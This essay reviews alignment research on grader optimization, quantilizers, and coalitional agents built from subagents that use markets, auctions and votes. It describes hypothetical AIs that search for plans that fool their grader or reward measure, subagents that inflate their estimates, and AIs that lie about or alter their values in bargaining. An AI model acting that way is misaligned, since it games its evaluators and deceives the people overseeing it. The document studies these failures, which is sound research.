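Turner considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. An actor that wants only a high score has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One possible son cares about working hard, and another cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second son gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that keeps him near the teacher, so he spends his time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he would look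 for whatever strange argument made his model of her give the highest rating.

The son doesn't tamper with anything, and the grader could be a mathematical function inside the agent. In another of Turner's examples, the grader is a group of simulated people who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce. At least one of all possible plans would probably impair their judgement and make them return an enormous number.

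Turner regards this as the optimizer's curse at its strongest. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, so there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and one in a billion fools the grader into giving it a top score. An agent that compares 1,000 random plans encounters such a plan about once in a million decisions. An agent that searches all the plans finds 10¹¹ of these and always picks one. The number of plans alone would do much less damage. If all the plans were equally good and had independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the highest-rated of the 10²⁰ plans would be overrated by less than 10σ.

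Searching for the grader's errors is a third source of overvaluation. With honest error, plans are generated independently of the grader's errors, and some happen to be overrated. With inflation, a subagent reports a value higher than its own estimate. When the search targets the grader's errors, the score is the grader's actual estimate, and the plan ranks first because that estimate is too high.

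The remedies for honest error and inflation can therefore fail when a plan is built to fool the grader. An agent that has measured the grader's errors on ordinary plans will shrink such a plan's score far too little. Charging the actor for what it promises helps if the agent later observes what the plan was worth, but not if the plan also fools the measure of reward, or if the first such plan does irreparable damage.

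Turner would rather build an agent that cares about diamonds than one that cares about evaluations of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The first kind of agent can still compare plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he isn't trying to find the plan that would get the highest possible rating. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

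Turner's proposal addresses only the search for errors. An agent that compares a few plans still tends to overrate the winner a little, which he accepts as an everyday mistake. He also describes the agent's values as parts, called shards, that bid for and against plans. He describes no penalty for bidding too high, so shards could still inflate their bids.

### Would a capable agent search this way?

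One reader of Turner's essay pointed out that an agent that searches every plan predicts the results of carrying out each plan, but never the results of using a given method to generate plans. An agent that also evaluated its methods would predict that an exhaustive search returns a plan that fools its own grader, and it would use another method. If so, the problem might disappear as agents become more capable.

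Turner agrees that intelligent agents will want to avoid the optimizer's curse, because avoiding it gets them more of what they want. But this depends on what they want. An agent that wants diamonds gets fewer of them if it chooses a plan that fools its own diamond estimate, whereas an agent that wants a high estimate gets what it wants from that plan. Foresight therefore protects the first kind of agent, which Turner recommends, but makes the second kind more dangerous.

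An agent with foresight also needs to know something about where its grader fails. In the earlier example, 1% of a language model's answers were worthless but got top scores. An agent that knew this would generate about ten answers and stop. Another critic argued that anyone who could identify and exclude the misleading plans would already have solved much of the problem. An agent with limited time has to skip most plans, but there is no reason to expect the misleading ones to be among those it skips.

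A defender of Turner's view replied that a trained actor doesn't consult its grader about every possible plan. It acts on habits that earned good scores in training, so it won't have learned to seek counterfeit money if it never made any there. The critic answered that training would still pass on the grader's biases. If the grader overvalued blue diamonds, the actor would learn to value blueness and might paint its diamonds if it found blue paint.

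Other readers doubted that an agent could do without exhaustive search. One argued that an AI that maximises would beat one that doesn't in a fair fight, so safety should not require giving up the maximum rule. Turner thought the maximiser would do worse, because it would have to spend effort protecting its grader from its own search. The reader then asked whether an agent that excludes some plans isn't still maximising over the rest, and noted that people who consider few plans still fall for scams and join cults. Turner attributed most of these cases to deliberate deception by others. The reader replied that many strange ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner conceded that this raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are.

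Turner's critics also compared an agent's grader to a charitable foundation. Applicants design proposals to please the people who assess them, yet foundations respond by improving their assessments, and nobody concludes that grant-making can't work. Turner agrees that assessors should protect themselves where such applicants already exist, but someone designing an agent from scratch doesn't have to fill it with parts that try to fool each other. The comparison suits an agent whose subagents have their own aims, because that agent already contains the equivalent of applicants.

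Turner's position is weakest on how to produce an agent that cares about the right thing. He cites people who value hard work as proof that such minds are possible, and suggests rewarding the behaviour when it occurs, but he doesn't claim to know a reliable method.

### Does softmax help?

One commenter argued that the whole debate starts from a mistaken premise, because practical planners face so much uncertainty that they use something closer to softmax than to the maximum rule. Another replied that softmax still gives almost all the probability to an option whose estimated value is far higher than the rest.

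As with gross honest errors, this reply is correct when scores have no ceiling. A ceiling protects the agent but leaves it with mediocre plans. In the example with 10²⁰ plans, suppose ordinary plans' scores are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If the agent caps scores at 1, softmax over all the plans with β = 10 picks a misleading plan only about once in ten million decisions, but the plans it picks score about 0.6 on average, only one standard deviation better than a random plan.

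Adding a penalty for unusual plans and then taking the highest total doesn't solve the problem either. This rule still picks a single plan, which the grader may badly overrate. A commenter gave the example of asking the language model GPT-3 for a long essay in praise of a company. He argued that sampling from the model should give a reasonable essay, while searching for the single most probable text would tend to give the word "good" over and over. To stay close to ordinary behaviour, an agent has to keep its whole distribution of choices close, which requires some randomness.

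### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such rule, quantilization, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the probability that a person would carry out each one. It sorts the plans by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the plans' relative probabilities unchanged.

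No plan can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If γ(a) is the trusted probability of plan a and c(a) is its hidden harm, which is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that drawing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of drawing from the whole trusted distribution, and drawing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times.

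In the example with 10²⁰ plans, if the trusted distribution is a random draw from all of them and q is one in 10,000, the quantilizer has a one in 100,000 chance of picking a misleading plan, however high such plans score. The plans it picks score about 0.90 on average, compared with 0.60 for softmax with a ceiling. If q were one in a billion or less, it would always pick a misleading plan.

*When to use quantilization* explains why no other rule with the same average score can guarantee less harm. If a rule makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely, all the harm might lie in that plan. Among the rules that stay within the 1/q limit, the quantilizer gets the highest average score.

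Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so best-of-10 has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But its chosen answer is at the 91st percentile of scores on average, while the quantilizer's is at the 95th. In the example with 1% worthless answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.14 gets an average true value of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for best-of-10.

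The guarantee depends on how rare bad plans are in the trusted distribution. If one plan in 10,000 were misleading instead of one in a billion, the same quantilizer might pick only misleading plans. Turner asks where the distribution would come from, and whether any value of q would leave the agent with plans that mostly produce real diamonds. A distribution based on human behaviour includes human mistakes and fraud, and if these score well, the quantilizer can make them 1/q times as common.

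MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions with q = 0.1 each time, a particular sequence of choices can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Choosing the whole sequence at once with q = 0.1 would limit the factor to ten, but the agent would have to plan everything in advance.

The bound also assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden harm of 1,000 and another plan in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000, so they cancel out under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that keeps the harmful plans and drops the beneficial ones loses 100 on average. If hidden effects can be unboundedly good or bad, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If hidden harm has a fixed limit and hidden benefits don't, *When to use quantilization* recommends comparing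 imitation with choosing the highest-scoring plan.

One worry about agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximiser to do the job for them. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to do this, provided the trusted distribution rarely includes building one.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) generalizes the idea behind the bound. If the gap between score and true value can't exceed some known function of the distance from a trusted policy, then limiting that distance limits the overestimate. This limit is on the largest possible overestimate, which an agent may never reach. Setting it requires knowing how large the errors can get at each distance, so it can be too loose to be useful.

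A quantilizer thus limits the damage from a search for errors and from rare, large honest errors. It helps less with ordinary noise. If ten plans are equally good and equally likely under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks one of the two plans with the highest reported values. The chosen plan's reported value is then 1.27σ too high on average, compared with 1.54σ under the maximum rule.

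It also leaves subagents an incentive to inflate their reports. In the same example, the subagents with the two highest reports each have a 50% chance of control, and the third has none. The third subagent can gain a 50% chance by raising its report just above the second-highest. The jump that Ngo worries about has moved down to the cutoff, although a subagent above the cutoff gains nothing by exaggerating further. If the trusted distribution were an even draw from all submitted plans, a subagent could also gain by submitting many near-copies of its own plan. Because plans below the cutoff have no chance of being chosen, the rule can't use the weighted scores that make honesty strictly best in decision markets.

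### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's coalitional design addresses inflation by giving subagents a reason to be honest. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, he came to the idea by asking whether the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs must converge on maximising one simple thing. One reason they might not is that the AIs would protect their existing goals. His 2025 sketch describes how parts with different goals could share one agent, using separate methods for predictions, actions and values.

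For predictions, he proposes a market. The standard approach in active inference averages the subagents' predictions, weighted by confidence, and gives credit in the same proportions, so a subagent can gain influence by overstating its confidence. If two subagents predict 0.4 and 0.6 with equal confidence, the average is 0.5, but it rises to 0.56 if the second claims four times the precision. In a prediction market, subagents instead buy claims they consider underpriced and sell those they consider overpriced, so false confidence loses them money. They can also specialise, and profit by correcting logical inconsistencies between prices.

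Ngo doubts that a prediction market could choose actions. A trader who expects a complex plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but a subagent that wants the plan to happen has to coordinate all the parts. He therefore proposes auctions for control of a whole plan.

*MarketBench* (2026), which examines AI agents as bidders, suggests also assessing centrally how trustworthy each bid is. An agent that costs more but bids accurately may then be the better choice. The paper also proposes that agents submit a schedule showing how their chance of success and the time they need depend on their budget, so that the buyer could choose a budget instead of accepting the one each agent assumed. Like shrinkage, a trustworthiness score discounts unreliable estimates, and it needs a record of past bids.

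Markets and auctions don't suit values, because no later event shows which values were right. A market on tomorrow's weather settles tomorrow, and an auction settles when the reward arrives. But if one subagent wants the agent to rest more and another wants it to work more, no observation can prove either wrong. Since the subagents can't profit from being right about values, Ngo would have them vote.

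Ngo favours random ballots. On their own they can miss a compromise that everyone likes, but he expects subagents to bargain. Suppose two subagents each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. Each has an expected value of 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.8 if they agree to vote for the compromise. Repeated bargains of this kind could build larger coalitions.

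Ngo acknowledges that bargaining lets a subagent gain by starting from an extreme position to win concessions. If the first subagent credibly threatens to vote for something the second values at −1, the second expects only 0 without a deal, and should accept any compromise worth more than 0 instead of insisting on more than 0.5. Random ballots give voters reason to be truthful only when they act alone, and threats let them gain by misstating or even changing their preferences.

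The votes also have to determine the payments in the auctions. Ngo suggests judging plans by how far their outcomes diverge from the probability distribution that the vote produces. Under this rule, a subagent that can shift the vote towards outcomes it achieves with few resources also profits in the auction.

Within those limits, the auctions reduce both inflation and honest overestimation over time, since a subagent that repeatedly promises too much runs out of wealth. They don't discourage subagents from searching for errors, because a subagent still profits from a plan that exploits errors in how reward is measured. In Turner's terms, the auction is another grader that every subagent has a reason to study.

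Ngo calls his proposal vague and tentative. One commenter objected that a safe agent needs stable goals, and that conflict between parts that are not fully rational makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict.

### Should subagents merge into one maximiser?

Another objection is that capable agents would not keep competing inside a coalition. If two AIs combine, they should want a result on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain without the other losing. They would reach it by becoming a single expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest average value on one fixed scale. That scale would be a weighted sum of their two original scales, with weights they settle by bargaining. If the bargain falls on a flat stretch of the frontier, they might toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become.

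Ngo thinks such mergers are too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and value each extra cake as much as the last. If the merged agent puts more weight on Alice's utility than Bob's, it gives her all the cake. If the weights are equal, it has no preference about who gets the cake, and a tiny incentive could change the whole allocation.

A commenter replied that Alice and Bob might welcome this arrangement. Suppose they have four units of money between them, and a cake will cost 1 unit for one of them and 2 for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the money evenly, each gets either two cakes or one, an average of 1.5. If the merged agent spends all the money on cakes for whoever gets the lower price, each has an equal chance of getting four cakes or none, an average of 2.

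Ngo answered that this works only under idealised conditions. Each party has an incentive to misstate its costs, and whoever ends up with no cake has an incentive to break the agreement. He compared a merger to a marriage in which the couple could make perfectly consistent decisions if one partner became a dictator who took account of the other's wishes. The other partner would refuse, because nothing would force the dictator to keep doing so. So both keep some power and accept some inefficiency, as democratic countries do.

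Critics suggested that AIs wouldn't need to trust each other if they jointly supervised the building of a successor that contains the merged scale. Ngo replied that this requires each AI's values to be written down explicitly, and a neural network's values are not. Joint supervision also doesn't stop an AI from lying about its values. An AI could claim that it gets very angry without cake, then modify itself to make the claim true if the better bargain is worth the change. A critic thought that superintelligent AIs could work out each other's real values from historical records. Ngo doubted this, because an AI's ability to deceive would grow along with its rival's ability to detect deception.

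A merged agent would have no parts competing for control, so no part would have a reason to inflate its estimates. The incentive to exaggerate would instead arise while the subagents negotiated the weights, when a single lie could have permanent effects. The merged agent could still make honest errors, and if it searched all plans for the highest score, it would also face Turner's problem.

A different critic argued that incentive-compatibility is too weak a test for a coalition, because any rule has an equivalent under which honesty is the best strategy. The equivalent rule collects honest values and then replaces them with what each subagent would have reported under the original rule. For example, when subagents that want only control all report the highest value allowed, the agent has to pick at random. The honest equivalent ignores the reports and picks at random too, so no subagent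 gains by lying, but the choices are just as bad. A rule for subagents therefore has to be judged by the plans it selects as well as by whether it rewards honesty.

### Pooling what subagents want

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when subagents benefit from forming one agent. As in active inference, they treat each subagent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, which represents both its predictions and its preferences. They define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, because neural networks such as language models are trained to maximise this kind of score.

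The subagents' distributions can be pooled linearly or logarithmically, using weights βᵢ that add up to one (unrelated to the sharpness of softmax). A linear pool takes the weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to one. Applying softmax to the weighted sum of the subagents' utilities gives the logarithmic pool.

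A subagent gains from a pool P if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution. The gain is

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H is entropy and KL is the divergence between the two distributions. The entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, so in a linear pool the weighted sum of the gains can't be positive. If one subagent gains, another must lose. With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't benefit everyone either, because it always lies between the subagents' distributions and so moves at least one of them away from the outcome it prefers.

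With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can make every subagent better off. In the table, two equally weighted subagents both favour outcome X, but each finds the other's second choice almost unacceptable.

| Distribution | X | Y | Z | First subagent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent's own | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | −0.62 |
| Second subagent's own | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.299 | −2.32 |
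| Linear pool | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −1.47 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | −0.53 |

The second subagent's results mirror the first's, so both gain from the logarithmic pool and lose from the linear one. Lee and colleagues point out that a linear pool amounts to letting a randomly chosen subagent dictate the result. Random ballots also do this when nobody bargains, which suggests that Ngo's voting scheme depends heavily on bargaining, which also makes threats profitable.

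For some collections of subagents, no choice of weights lets every subagent gain. Even when an agent gains by joining a larger one, its own subagents may lose. For example, an agent with one part that wants to sleep and another that wants to work might benefit from joining a productive group, while the part that wants to sleep does not. Lee and colleagues present these results as a mathematical baseline and don't claim that the components correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network.

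The theorems take each subagent's distribution as given, so they don't show that subagents would report it honestly. In the example, the first subagent can raise its expected utility from −0.53 to −0.45 by reporting probabilities of 0.999 for X and 0.0005 each for Y and Z. The exaggeration favours an outcome both subagents want, but it shows that logarithmic pooling rewards overstatement even though the pool changes smoothly with every report.

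Logarithmic pooling offers some protection against choosing a plan because of one subagent's error. If one subagent wrongly gives an outcome a high probability but another gives it a probability close to zero, the pooled probability stays low. The protection fails if every subagent makes this mistake, and the same feature lets a dishonest subagent nearly veto any outcome by claiming that it is almost impossible.
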